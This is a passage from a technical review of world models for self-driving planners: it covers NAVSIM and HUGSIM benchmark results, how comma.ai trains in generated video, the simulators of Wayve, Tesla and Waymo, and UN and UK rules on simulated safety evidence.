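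*Epona* (2025) also predicts video and a path, and scores 86.2. *DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Epona's video and path as separate outputs produced in parallel. If so, Epona's plan does not depend on the finished frames, so its score shows little about the value of generating them.

### DriveVLA-W0: frame prediction as a training signal

A planner that learns by copying human paths gets little information from each recorded scene. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, encode a NAVSIM path in about six tokens, yet their network has some eight billion parameters to adjust. A small camera image of 256 × 144 pixels contains far more to learn from, such as which objects move and how the view changes when the car turns. They therefore train the network to predict images as well as paths:

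loss = path loss + α × image loss

The constant α sets how much the images count. DriveVLA-W0 comes in two versions. One represents images as a sequence of tokens and learns to predict them one by one. The other passes continuous image features to a diffusion model, which learns to generate the next frame. The current frame would be unsuitable as a target because the features already contain it, so the diffusion model could simply reproduce it. Neither version generates images while driving.

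Li and colleagues trained both versions with and without image prediction on up to 70 million frames from a private dataset. They tested them on 100 difficult scenarios, measuring the average distance from the human path over three seconds:

| Training frames | Token version: path error | Token version: collisions | Feature version: path error | Feature version: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
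| 70,000 | 2.85 → 2.75 m | −3% | 3.15 → 2.53 m | −12% |
| 700,000 | 1.54 → 1.60 m | −8% | 1.42 → 1.34 m | +11% |
| 70 million | 1.48 → 1.06 m | −20% | 1.11 → 1.06 m | −16% |

(Each cell shows the effect of adding image prediction.)

They conclude that image prediction makes additional data more valuable. In the token version, the improvement in path error does grow with more data, from 4% to 29%, but in the feature version it shrinks from 20% to 4%. Collisions are the better measure because distance from the human path predicts driving quality poorly, and collisions fell in both versions at 70 million frames. With only 100 test scenarios, the changes at smaller scales could easily be chance.

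Image prediction greatly raised NAVSIM scores, from 68.7 to 80.7 for the token version and from 70.3 to 83.9 for the feature version. But both starting scores were low. A small network that receives only the car's own motion, with no camera, scores 65.6, so the large models had learned little from the images before the researchers added image prediction.

Image prediction also helped the network apply what it had learned on one dataset to another. NAVSIM uses recordings from the nuPlan dataset but leaves out most of the easy driving. When Li and colleagues trained the token version on nuPlan first, its NAVSIM score fell from 68.7 to 62.2 without image prediction and rose from 80.7 to 85.6 with it. They attribute the drop to the network learning nuPlan's typical paths too well, and the gain to what it learned about the appearance of traffic, which was useful in both datasets.

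A smaller network that uses the large one's features then raised the score to 88.4 and cut planning time from 118 to 74 milliseconds on an H200, a newer processor than the A800. A version that also uses a set of typical paths as starting points scored 90.2, but the 74-millisecond planning time does not apply to it.

In one failure that Li and colleagues show, the model does not predict oncoming cars at a complex junction, and the planner turns left into their path. The same network produces the video and the plan, and it failed to account for the cars in both. The error in the video did not directly cause the error in the plan, because the planner never uses the predicted frame.

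### DriveLaW: planning from an unfinished video

While the car is driving, DriveLaW runs only the first of the 30 noise-removal steps its video model would need to generate a video. It passes the scene features computed by that point to a much smaller network, which plans the path without waiting for a video.

DriveLaW scores 89.1, but its plans got worse when it used features from later steps. The score fell to 86.9 with the fifth step and 23.2 with the tenth. Xia and colleagues attribute this to details in the later features that do not matter for driving. That might explain the first drop, but 23.2 is barely better than the score of about 21 for holding a constant velocity, so something in the training may also have failed.

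The researchers also compared three kinds of input for the planner. Top-down scene features scored 84.1, features from a vision-language model 86.5, and the video features 89.1. This isn't a direct test of representations, because the features came from networks with different training. The vision-language row also matches every subscore of a separate planner, ReCogDrive, in the paper's main table, so it may be ReCogDrive's published result rather than a new run with everything else held fixed.

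A cleaner result is that DriveLaW scored higher with more driving video. It scored 85.9 with none, 87.0 with 76,000 clips and 89.1 with 7.6 million.

### Latent futures

LAW, an early planner of this kind, learns to predict features of the future scene as an extra training task, much as DriveVLA-W0 predicts images. LAW scores 84.6.

*DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the predicted features as an input to the planner. Its prediction is action-conditioned, so the model needs the ego vehicle's path to predict the future, but it also needs the predicted future to plan that path. It therefore starts with a rough path that assumes constant acceleration. The planner is a diffusion model that gradually removes noise from a path, so later steps can use the partly finished path instead. During training, the planner first receives features that draw on the real future, and predicted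 features gradually replace them. DriveFuture scores 90.7.

*Bridging Scene Generation and Planning* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldDrive, which comes closest to Drive-WM's original idea. Its video model can generate the future for each candidate path, but WorldDrive uses that model only in training. A small network learns to directly produce features similar to the video model's, and WorldDrive uses them to score the candidates while driving. Planning takes 53 milliseconds on an A800, a sixteenth of Policy World Model's time. Using these features to help choose among the candidates raised the score from 87.0 to 88.1, and training on more data raised it to 89.0.

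PlanWAM differs from the others in how it decides what a latent future should contain. A network that learns to predict general image features may spend much of its capacity on trees and buildings. Xu and colleagues let the planning task select the content, in two stages of training:

1. One network receives the past and the real future: camera images from one, two, three and four seconds ahead. It compresses them into 256 vectors. A planner uses these to propose 64 paths, and a scorer picks one. Training adjusts the vectors so that the proposals and the choice improve.
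2. The researchers freeze that network. A second one, which receives only the past, learns to predict the same 256 vectors and to plan with them.

Apart from small terms that keep the vectors distinct, the loss in the second stage is:

loss = path loss + scoring loss + 0.05 × mean (predicted vector − vector from the real future)²

The path loss counts only the proposal nearest to the human path, like the winner-take-all rule in trajectory forecasting. For the scoring loss, NAVSIM's simulator runs all 64 proposals, and the scorer learns to predict their subscores. After training, PlanWAM uses only the second network and takes 342 milliseconds to produce a plan on an A800 GPU.

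None of the 256 vectors gives an object's position or the probability that it will move. A rule such as RSS would therefore still need a separate object detector, and an engineer investigating a crash would have no predicted path to compare with what happened.

An occupancy forecast is easier to check because the planner can test whether its path crosses a filled space. Drive-OccWorld, which plans with such forecasts, had a collision rate of 0.11% in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes, against 0.19% for LAW and 0.07% for Policy World Model. As with Drive-WM's results, small differences are hard to interpret because the test is mostly straight driving.

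### Published scores and planning times

UniAD, an older planner that forecasts the motion of tracked objects, represents the object-based approach in this comparison. *ReDrive* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that predicts future features only during training.

| System | What it predicts | Prediction runs while driving? | PDMS | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | object motion | yes | 83.4 | – |
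| LAW | latent future | not needed | 84.6 | – |
| Epona | frames | optional | 86.2 | – |
| Policy World Model | frames | yes | 88.1 | 850 ms |
| DriveVLA-W0, fast version | frames | no | 88.4 | 74 ms |
| WorldDrive | latent future | yes | 89.0 | 53 ms |
| DriveLaW | frames | first step only | 89.1 | – |
| DriveVLA-W0, with typical paths | frames | no | 90.2 | – |
| DriveFuture | latent future | yes | 90.7 | – |
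| ReDrive | latent future | no | 91.0 | – |
| DrivoR | nothing | – | 93.1 | – |
| PlanWAM | latent future | yes | 93.8 | 342 ms |

Some papers also give a score of 93.0 for DriveVLA-W0 and 93.6 for WorldDrive. According to Gui and colleagues, these come from generating six paths and using the benchmark's own scorer to pick the best, which a real car cannot do. WorldDrive's score does show that its six candidates usually include a good path. The path it selects itself scores 4.6 points lower, so better selection could raise its score substantially.

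### How much the future adds to PlanWAM

Xu and colleagues retrained PlanWAM with different kinds of future information:

| Future information | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 93.4 |
| Predicted features, trained to match general image features | 93.5 |
| Predicted features, shaped by the planning loss | 93.8 |
| Features computed from the real future | 95.0 |

General features of the future raised the score by only 0.1 points over using none, and shaping them for planning added another 0.3. The total gain of 0.4 points equals turning about 49 of the 12,146 test scenes from complete failures into perfect drives. The paper reports one score per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.1 may be due to chance.

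Most of the gain came from choosing among the candidate paths. When PlanWAM used the predicted future only to generate paths, it scored 93.5, the same as when prediction served only as an extra training task. When it used the predicted future only to choose a path, it scored 93.7. One of the 64 candidates is often good enough already, so the planner mainly needs to identify which ones another vehicle will block. WorldDrive's result fits this explanation.

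The score of 95.0 cannot be treated as what a perfect forecast of traffic would achieve, because the real future also reveals where the human drove. The images come from cameras on the moving car, and one of the paper's formulas also lists the car's own future states as an input. A network could work out the human's path from these images and copy it, which alone would score about 94.8. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the remaining 1.2 points a better forecast of other road users could recover.

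Making the predicted vectors more accurate did not always help either. In the final system, their average similarity to the real ones is 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving accuracy more weight in training raised the similarity to 0.95 but lowered the score to 93.7. In another run, the researchers kept the planner fixed after the first stage and trained only the prediction. The similarity reached 0.96, but the score fell to 93.0, lower than with no future at all. A planner trained on the real future apparently relies on details that the prediction gets wrong, and it has to learn which parts of the prediction are reliable.

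How PlanWAM handles past frames affected its score at least as much as predicting the future did. It compresses its camera history into 128 vectors and gives the most vectors to recent frames. Reversing that allocation lowered the score from 93.8 to 92.9, a bigger change than removing future prediction caused.

Xu and colleagues also report fewer dangerous failures than in their base model, which has neither the new history compression nor a predicted future. Scenes with a score of zero fell from 314 to 237. Cases where the planner had a better path but picked a bad one fell by 87, so other failures must have risen by about ten.

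However, the base model collides more often than the published DrivoR, even though both score 93.1. PlanWAM has the same collision score as DrivoR (98.9) and nearly the same time-to-collision score (96.3 against 96.2). Its largest advantage over DrivoR is in progress (91.0 against 89.1). The choice of baseline therefore determines whether PlanWAM's extra points represent safer or faster driving.

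### Gains in other systems

Several of the papers contain a test that adds or removes a prediction. The last column gives the gain as a share of the points that the planner was missing from 100:

| System | Prediction added | Without | With | Share of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLA-W0, token version | frames, in training | 68.7 | 80.7 | 38% |
| DriveVLA-W0, feature version | frames, in training | 70.3 | 83.9 | 46% |
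| WorldDrive | latent future, to choose a path | 87.0 | 88.1 | 8% |
| Policy World Model | ten frames, while driving | 87.3 | 88.1 | 6% |
| ReDrive | latent future, in training | 89.2 | 89.9 | 6% |
| PlanWAM | latent future, in training and while driving | 93.4 | 93.8 | 6% |

The two large gains came from the planners with the lowest scores. The other planners recovered a similarly small share of their missing points whether they predicted frames or latent features.

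These small gains understate how much video helps the planners, because several had already learned from video before the test. Policy World Model, for example, had the same YouTube training with and without predicted frames. WorldDrive gained 2.0 points when its planner started from networks that had learned to generate driving video, and DriveLaW gained 3.2 from training on its driving clips. Learning from video beforehand therefore seems to raise scores more than running a prediction while driving does, and it adds no computing time then.

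Zhu and colleagues provide further support. They continued training three networks on the same driving footage, then used the same method to train each one to plan. The two that had learned from single images scored 84.4 and 83.9, while the one that had learned to fill in missing parts of video clips scored 89.9. The networks also differed in their earlier training, so learning from video may not explain the whole gap.

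### What the benchmark leaves out

NAVSIM's traffic does not react to the ego vehicle, so predicting how other drivers would respond to each path does not raise DriveFuture's or WorldDrive's scores. This limitation also affects PlanWAM's training, because its scorer learns from NAVSIM's simulator and the scoring loss helps determine which information the latent future retains. Features that predict how traffic would respond to the ego vehicle do not improve the scores of simulated paths, so training does not encourage PlanWAM to retain them. The scorer also learns the benchmark's definition of good driving, which gives PlanWAM an advantage unrelated to prediction. PDM-Closed had a similar advantage in the nuPlan challenge.

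NAVSIM v2 adds checks such as whether the car obeys traffic lights and keeps to its lane. On its standard test set, PlanWAM scores 90.9, ReDrive 90.8 and the recorded human drivers 90.3. ReDrive does not predict anything on the road, so PlanWAM's prediction step seems to make little difference on this test set. Both planners also score about half a point above the human drivers, so it is doubtful that further gains mean better driving.

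The harder, two-stage version of the test leaves more room for improvement. WorldDrive scores 34.9 on it and ReDrive scores 34.4, while DiffusionDrive, which plans without a world model, scores 27.5. Hong and colleagues report 55.5 for DriveFuture. Each score measures a whole system, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of the difference is due to prediction.

### Closed-loop scores on HUGSIM

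HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. It reconstructs the recorded streets in 3D and generates new camera images from wherever the planner steers the car. Its 436 public scenarios have four levels of difficulty. The easy ones have no added vehicles. The medium ones usually add one that drives at constant speed, and the hardest add several that try to intercept the ego vehicle. The HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by the average quality of driving along it:

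HD-Score = route completion × average over time of [NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 7]

The letters have the same meanings as in the PDMS formula. PlanWAM drove in HUGSIM without any further training:

| Planner | What it predicts | Route completed | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | object motion | 27.9 | 12.3 |
| LTF | nothing | 41.4 | 24.8 |
| UniAD | object motion | 40.6 | 28.9 |
| Latent-WAM | latent future | 45.9 | 28.9 |
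| PlanWAM | latent future | 53.7 | 38.7 |

PlanWAM beats UniAD by almost ten points, a much larger gap than any among the best planners on NAVSIM. This lead shows that PlanWAM can keep driving while dealing with the consequences of its own decisions, including on streets from datasets it did not train on. But it is not evidence that predicting a latent future is better than forecasting objects, because scores differ as much within each approach as they do between PlanWAM and UniAD. Latent-WAM also predicts a latent future and scores the same as UniAD, while VAD forecasts objects and scores less than half as much as UniAD.

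PlanWAM also has 64 proposals, a trained scorer and a newer image network than UniAD. DrivoR would be a much closer comparison, but the HUGSIM results include neither DrivoR nor a version of PlanWAM without the predicted future. The added vehicles are unlike most real traffic. A car that tries to cause a crash tests how well a planner avoids danger, but not whether it can predict that an ordinary driver will yield.

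To compare the representations fairly, researchers could give the same planner trajectory forecasts in one run, predicted frames in a second and both in a third. The published ablations of PlanWAM, DriveLaW, DriveVLA-W0 and Policy World Model do not include this test. The third run would be particularly useful because it would show whether predicted frames help a planner that already has good object forecasts.

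## comma.ai, Wayve and Tesla: training and testing a driver in generated video

comma.ai sells a camera unit that owners fit to ordinary cars themselves. Its openpilot software then steers, accelerates and brakes within the lane, while the driver must stay ready to take over. The planner in the car generates no video, but it learned to drive partly from a video world model that comma.ai uses only in training. The British company Wayve and Tesla also generate driving video, mainly to test their software.

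All three companies use end-to-end planners, which a simulator like nuPlan cannot test because it supplies no camera images.

### Why copying good drivers fails

A planner that copies human drivers learns which action followed each recorded image. When it drives, its own steering determines what the camera records next. If its heading is off by half a degree at 20 m/s, the car drifts sideways at 20 × sin 0.5° ≈ 0.17 m/s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after about five seconds. Recordings of human drivers contain few examples of steering back from there, so the planner is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from its training data.

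Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, train comma.ai's planner in a simulator, where it can make such mistakes and learn to correct them:

1. The simulator starts from a real recording.
2. The planner chooses steering and acceleration from the images.
3. The simulator moves the car accordingly, adds disturbances such as a delay in the steering, and produces the images from the new position.
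4. A supervisor, which has more information than the planner, works out the right action from there. Training moves the planner's choice towards it.

Engineers call this on-policy training, where the "policy" is the planner. It requires realistic images from positions where no real car has been, and a correct action for each. comma.ai has built two simulators that supply the images.

### Moving a recorded image to a new viewpoint

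The older simulator uses geometry. Software estimates how far away everything in a recorded image is, then redraws the image as it would look from the new position. If the camera moves d metres sideways, a point Z metres ahead shifts by:

shift in pixels = f × d / Z

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera half a metre sideways shifts a parked car 10 m away by 50 pixels in the image and a building 50 m away by 10. If the software estimates the car's distance as 12 m, it shifts the car by only 42 pixels, leaving it 8 pixels from its correct position.

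This method, called reprojection, follows the commanded movement exactly. But a companion post to the paper, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists limitations. The software has to fill in whatever the original camera could not see. Reflections and lighting come out wrong, especially at night. Other drivers do not react, even if the simulated car swerves towards them.

To keep these flaws small, comma.ai usually keeps the simulated camera within 4 m of the recorded one. That is enough for practising steering but not changes of speed. A car that brakes gently, at 1 m/s², falls 4 m behind the recorded car after √(2 × 4 / 1) ≈ 2.8 s, when it has slowed by only 10 km/h.

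The planner can also learn to rely on flaws in the simulator's images. Suppose that shifting the view to the left always leaves a smear beside parked cars. The correct response to the shift is to steer right, so the planner can learn to steer right whenever it sees the smear, without learning to recognise its position in the lane. It would do well in the simulator but drift on the road, where there are no smears.

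### Future anchoring

The newer simulator is an action-conditioned video world model. It predicts the next frame, and a second output, the plan head, predicts the path the car should take from there. The same network can therefore supply both the images and the correct action.

The plan head learns from the paths of human drivers, which include few examples of steering back from the edge of a lane. If it received only past frames, it would therefore have the same weakness as the planner it supervises.

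comma.ai's solution is future anchoring. It gives the world model real frames from a few seconds later in the recording, so the model predicts:

p(next frame, plan | past frames, commanded movement, later real frames)

The later frames show where the human driver ended up. If the simulated car has strayed half a metre to the left, the model has to generate images and a plan that bring the car back to that place. The planner never receives the later frames, so it has to learn the same correction from past images, which are all it will have on the road.

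In comma.ai's examples, the anchor makes the generated car change lanes, or a traffic light turn green, to match the later frame. This is useful for teaching recovery, but it makes an anchored model unreliable for testing whether a plan is dangerous. Suppose the planner steers towards a pedestrian whom the human driver passed safely. The later frame shows the car past her on an open road, so the model will probably generate a way to get there without a collision. Yang and colleagues found a similar bias towards safe outcomes in models trained only on careful driving.

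| | Reprojection | Anchored video world model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new view | Recorded image and estimated distances | Generated from past and later frames |
| Follows the commanded movement | Exactly | Approximately |
| Other traffic | Does not react | Can react, but has to match the later frames |
| Range | Usually under 4 m | No fixed limit from geometry |
| Supplies the correct action | No, needs a separate supervisor | Yes |

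### Results in simulation and on the road

Goff and colleagues tested whether planners could keep to the centre of a lane in closed-loop simulation. A planner trained only by copying recordings succeeded in 5 of 24 runs. The planner trained with reprojection and the one trained with the world model each succeeded in all 24.

This is strong evidence that practice in a simulator corrects drift, but the test was too easy to show a difference between the two simulators. With only 24 runs, a planner that fails one run in ten would still pass them all about 8% of the time.

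Drivers also used the two planners on the road, for 47,047 and 40,026 trips. The trial was large for this field, and it shows that a planner trained in generated video can work in real cars. The drivers were supposed to supervise throughout, so the trial doesn't measure how safe either planner would be alone.

When the researchers commanded the car in the generated video to move off its path, it moved measurably less than it should have. A planner trained in such video could learn to underestimate the effect of its steering.

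### What later releases changed

comma.ai released openpilot 0.10 in August 2025, according to the *0.10.0 Release* notes. The company describes the paper's method as having shipped in that version, but its later post *openpilot 0.11* makes clear that only half of it had:

| Version | What supplies the correct action in training | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.10 | Hand-tuned controller | Reprojected |
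| 0.10 (August 2025) | World model | Reprojected |
| 0.11 (March 2026) | World model | Generated |

The hand-tuned controller calculated a drivable path from the car's current position to where a human would probably be, and engineers had to adjust how aggressively it did so. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the world model replaced this controller in training and, in Experimental mode, also replaced the one that managed speed on the road. In the default Chill mode, a conventional rule still controlled the distance to the car ahead.

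comma.ai prepared for generated images in stages. For version 0.10, it compressed and restored the reprojected images during training to check that the lost detail did not make the planner worse. *openpilot 0.10.3* changed the simulated disturbances to start at zero, because the new simulator needed runs to start on the recorded path, whereas reprojection can start a run with the car already out of place.

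*comma.ai openpilot*, by kvynlim, dates openpilot 0.11 to 17 March 2026. This version uses a world model with two billion parameters, which comma.ai trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, or almost five years. The model receives two seconds of past frames and one second of later frames, and generates up to seven seconds of video between them at five frames per second. One processor produces 12.2 frames per second, so a seven-second rollout takes about three seconds. That is too slow for planning on the road, but training does not have to run in real time.

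The main benefit was better speed control. Because of the 4 m limit, earlier planners had little practice at speeding up or slowing down, and they did not reliably choose a sensible speed on highways. comma.ai started the new planner at various speeds on an empty simulated highway and found that it settled more confidently on an appropriate one. Users of the test version also began to choose Experimental mode, in which the planner controls speed, over the conventional alternative. This suggests that they like how the car drives, but it does not show that the car crashes less.

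comma.ai also expects the new simulator to end the cheating, as long as the planner is smaller than the world model. The post reports no test of this. Even a small network can learn a simple cue, and generated video has systematic flaws of its own, such as moving the car too little. The company has reduced that particular fault by strengthening the influence of the commanded movement on each frame. It also reports that image quality improves with more data and a larger model, but, as with Vista, better-looking video does not guarantee that the car follows commands.

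Version 0.11 still runs a network in the car that detects lane lines, road edges and the vehicle ahead. The lane lines and road edges are only displayed, but the detection of the vehicle ahead can affect the car's driving as a fallback.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that cars using the devices had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane in five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11 others. The agency's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles.

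So far, the investigation provides no evidence about training in generated video. One of the two fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026, before version 0.11 came out. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the car was running FrogPilot, another developer's modified version of openpilot, and hit an empty police car that had its warning lights on.

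The fault could lie in the planner, the conventional rule for following the car ahead, the limits openpilot sets on braking, or a modification. comma.ai knew stopped vehicles were a weakness and warns of it on its website. Until version 0.10, the company left out 78% of low-speed frames when it trained the network to detect the vehicle ahead. It then reduced that share to 52% and tested the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car.

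The lane-centring test and the thousands of supervised trips could not have shown whether the car would stop in time. A planner can be excellent at staying in its lane and still hit a vehicle parked there. Testing for this requires many realistic encounters with stopped vehicles, including unusual ones such as a police car parked at an angle with its lights flashing.

### Generating scenes that nobody can stage

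Wayve's case for generated video starts with how rare such encounters are. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the United States and that only 0.064% of crashes are into a tree, which works out to one tree crash every 836 million miles. A company cannot wait for enough of these crashes to happen or safely stage them on public roads. It can stage hazards on test tracks, but only in simplified surroundings.

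Wayve's GAIA-2 model generates video for several camera views at once. According to the *GAIA-2* paper (2025), engineers can specify how the ego vehicle moves, where other road users are, the weather and the road layout. They can therefore make the roadside pedestrian step out half a second later, and repeat the scene at night or in rain.

In such a test, it does not matter that video models get the odds of a crossing wrong. The engineer simply decides that the pedestrian crosses and needs the model to show what follows. The odds can come from road data instead:

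crashes per mile = sum over scenarios of (occurrences per mile × share of test runs that end in a crash)

Generating the video still involves object trajectories. Someone has to specify where a pedestrian goes, and the video model turns that description into images that an end-to-end planner can use.

Wayve launched GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) describes it as built for evaluating end-to-end driving systems. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and EVMagz reports that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data. It can generate "what-if" versions of a scene and show the same scene as different vehicles' cameras would record it. Waymo also has a generative simulator, which produces lidar data as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026).

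Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the company's neural simulator at a computer vision workshop in October 2025, in a talk recorded as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). A summary posted by Sawyer Merritt lists three uses. Engineers can add a hazard to a scene, such as a pedestrian or a car cutting in. They can replay a past failure to check whether new software avoids it. And because the simulator runs in nearly real time, a person can drive in the generated world.

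When engineers replay a failure to test new software, the recorded images are valid only until the new software does something different from the old. If it brakes a second earlier, the video model has to generate every later frame, including the ones that show whether the car stops in time. In the case of the towed pickup in Phoenix, the new software could appear to have solved the problem if the video model gradually turned the pickup into an ordinary car.

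### When a generated test counts as evidence

A failure in generated video is easier to check than a pass. If the car hits a generated pedestrian, engineers can watch the video, judge whether the scene was realistic and look for the fault in the software, so the test is useful even if the simulator is often wrong. A pass is evidence of safety only if the real car would also have passed, which no one can establish by watching the video.

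Small disagreements between the simulator and reality matter because crashes are rare. Suppose a pedestrian steps out late once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits her in 1 of 1,000 generated runs. The formula gives one such collision every 100 million miles. If the real car would also have hit her in 5 other runs where the video shows her escaping, the simulator is right 99.5% of the time, but the true rate is about one collision every 17 million miles, six times as high.

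To show with 95% confidence that such false passes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, engineers would need about 3,000 matched real tests with no false passes. They might manage that for one scenario in one kind of weather, using a dummy on a test track, but they could not do it for every scenario that makes generated video attractive.

Engineers can check agreement on common events much more easily than on rare ones, but agreement on common events does not necessarily carry over to rare ones. Vista and GEM generate convincing ordinary traffic, yet both left out most of the real crashes in the dashcam test. The problem is worse if a company trains its planner and simulator on recordings from the same fleet. If those recordings don't include a pickup being towed backwards, the simulator is unlikely to reveal that the planner cannot handle one.

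The companies have published little about how closely their simulators match real driving. According to EVMagz, Wayve says that GAIA-3's results in early internal tests "align more closely" with those from real driving, but Wayve gives no figure. Accounts of Tesla's talk describe what its simulator can do but don't include any measurement of how often simulated and real outcomes match. Tesla should have the data to measure this. Teslarati reports that its fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, which must include many near misses and crashes. Engineers could start the simulator a few seconds before each one, give it the driver's real actions and count how often it produces the real outcome. Comma.ai has measured how well its generated car follows commands, which is necessary for matching real driving but doesn't show whether other road users behave realistically.

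Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark lets policymakers adequately judge whether a world model is suitable for safety-critical use.

### UN and UK rules on simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, number 185. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

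The rules allow simulation as part of that evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, so a manufacturer cannot rely on generated video alone. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must also meet "strict credibility criteria", so the manufacturer has to justify trusting the simulator as well as report its results.

There does not seem to be a single pass mark for this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that it relies on "safety assurance" rather than explicit performance metrics. This is an advantage for a new technology, because a simulator could meet a fixed score for image quality, for example, and still get crashes wrong. It also leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation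 Document for the ADS Regulations* covers how to demonstrate a simulator's credibility, but such guidance only explains the existing requirements.

The most useful provision for rare events may be the requirement that manufacturers monitor their vehicles on the road after approval and report serious occurrences. Engineers can compare each reported outcome with what their simulator would have predicted. The comparison comes too late to help the people involved in that incident, but it is one of the few ways to collect evidence about events that nobody can stage.

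The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves detailed technical requirements to later rules and does not itself set a test for the credibility of generated video. The DriveSafeSim project is investigating whether models like GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluation.

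## Waymo: objects in the car, generated sensor data in the simulator

Waymo's robotaxis plan using both a list of objects and learned features whose meaning engineers did not define. The company also uses a video world model in simulation.

### From sensors to a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a driving system with three connected networks:

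- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and a set of embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that the network learns to fill with useful information.
- The driving VLM is a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and gives it camera data, so that it can interpret rare and complicated scenes.
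- The world decoder receives the output of both. It forecasts what other road users will do and generates paths for the ego vehicle.

A separate validation layer then checks the paths.

Waymo trains the networks together. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that when the decoder chooses a wrong action in training, the correction also changes the encoder, which learns what to record about each object. According to the article, this probably works much like *MoST*, the Waymo experiment that gave a forecaster camera and lidar features as well as boxes. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the site that no fixed list of variables is enough for good driving. Embeddings can carry some of the information that such a list leaves out.

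The full networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks with the same structure to imitate them. A student could match its teacher in ordinary traffic but do worse in rare scenes, so engineers have to test the version that goes into the car.

### Why Waymo keeps explicit objects

Waymo explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout, even though the embeddings could contain the same information. None of the three reasons it gives is that a planner drives better with object boxes.

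One is safety checking on the road, which needs explicit positions.

Waymo also wants simulation that uses little compute and is physically correct. A hundred road users with eight numbers each take 800 numbers per time step, whereas a one-megapixel colour image takes three million. A simulator that moves boxes can also enforce physical limits that keep cars from vanishing or sliding sideways, as they sometimes do in generated video. It can add camera and lidar data when a test needs it.

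The last reason is that Waymo can verify the feedback. In reinforcement learning, the driving software tries actions in a simulator, and training strengthens the ones that score well. If the simulator has every position, it can use geometry to check whether two vehicles collided. A network that scores video directly can get this wrong, and training may then reward actions that exploit the error.

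Another Waymo AI system, the Critic, searches real and simulated drives for bad driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, warns that without a good critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three may share that model's gaps.

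Explicit objects help engineers find such gaps, because they can compare the encoder's list with what they know was in a recorded scene. But engineers can learn less about the plan from the list than they could in Uber's software, because Waymo's decoder also receives the embeddings. If the list included a pedestrian and the path still went through her, engineers would know that the car had detected her, but the reason for the path could lie in the embeddings, which they can't interpret.

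### What is known about the validation layer

According to the August post, the validation layer is a separate, AI-based system in the car that checks every proposed path for collision risks and against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path fails, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so at least part of it is learned.

Waymo has not published the limits, how often the layer rejects a path, how often it does so wrongly, or what the car does after a rejection. The car's response matters on a freeway, where stopping suddenly can cause a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a public formula that outsiders can check, and Koopman and colleagues found an error in it.

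Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say where it gets its information. The December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the world decoder's outputs, so at least some of the layer's input seems to come from the same network that proposes the paths.

Suppose that of every 100 dangerous paths, 90 are bad choices based on a correct object list and 10 go through an object that the encoder missed. A layer that detects objects for itself and catches 99% of both kinds lets one dangerous path through. A layer that is just as good at catching bad choices but relies on the encoder's list lets about 11 through, because it can't check for objects that aren't on the list. Wrong forecasts cause the same problem. If the layer had checked a path against the wrong forecast for the towed pickup, it would have approved the path.

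The backstop did not prevent the closed-lane incidents on freeways in October and November 2026. Either it did not detect the closures or it allowed the paths anyway. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many other bad paths it stopped.

### Fires and hand signals

If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, a collision check won't stop the car from driving past it. Waymo uses this example to explain the purpose of the vision-language model, which can recognise the fire and send a signal that makes the car turn around or take another route. The August post adds the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand around a crash.

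Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. According to Understanding AI, these models generate an answer piece by piece, so the delay can be long and hard to predict, and they sometimes overlook objects or invent them. Waymo therefore uses the faster encoder to support moment-to-moment control and the vision-language model to provide hints.

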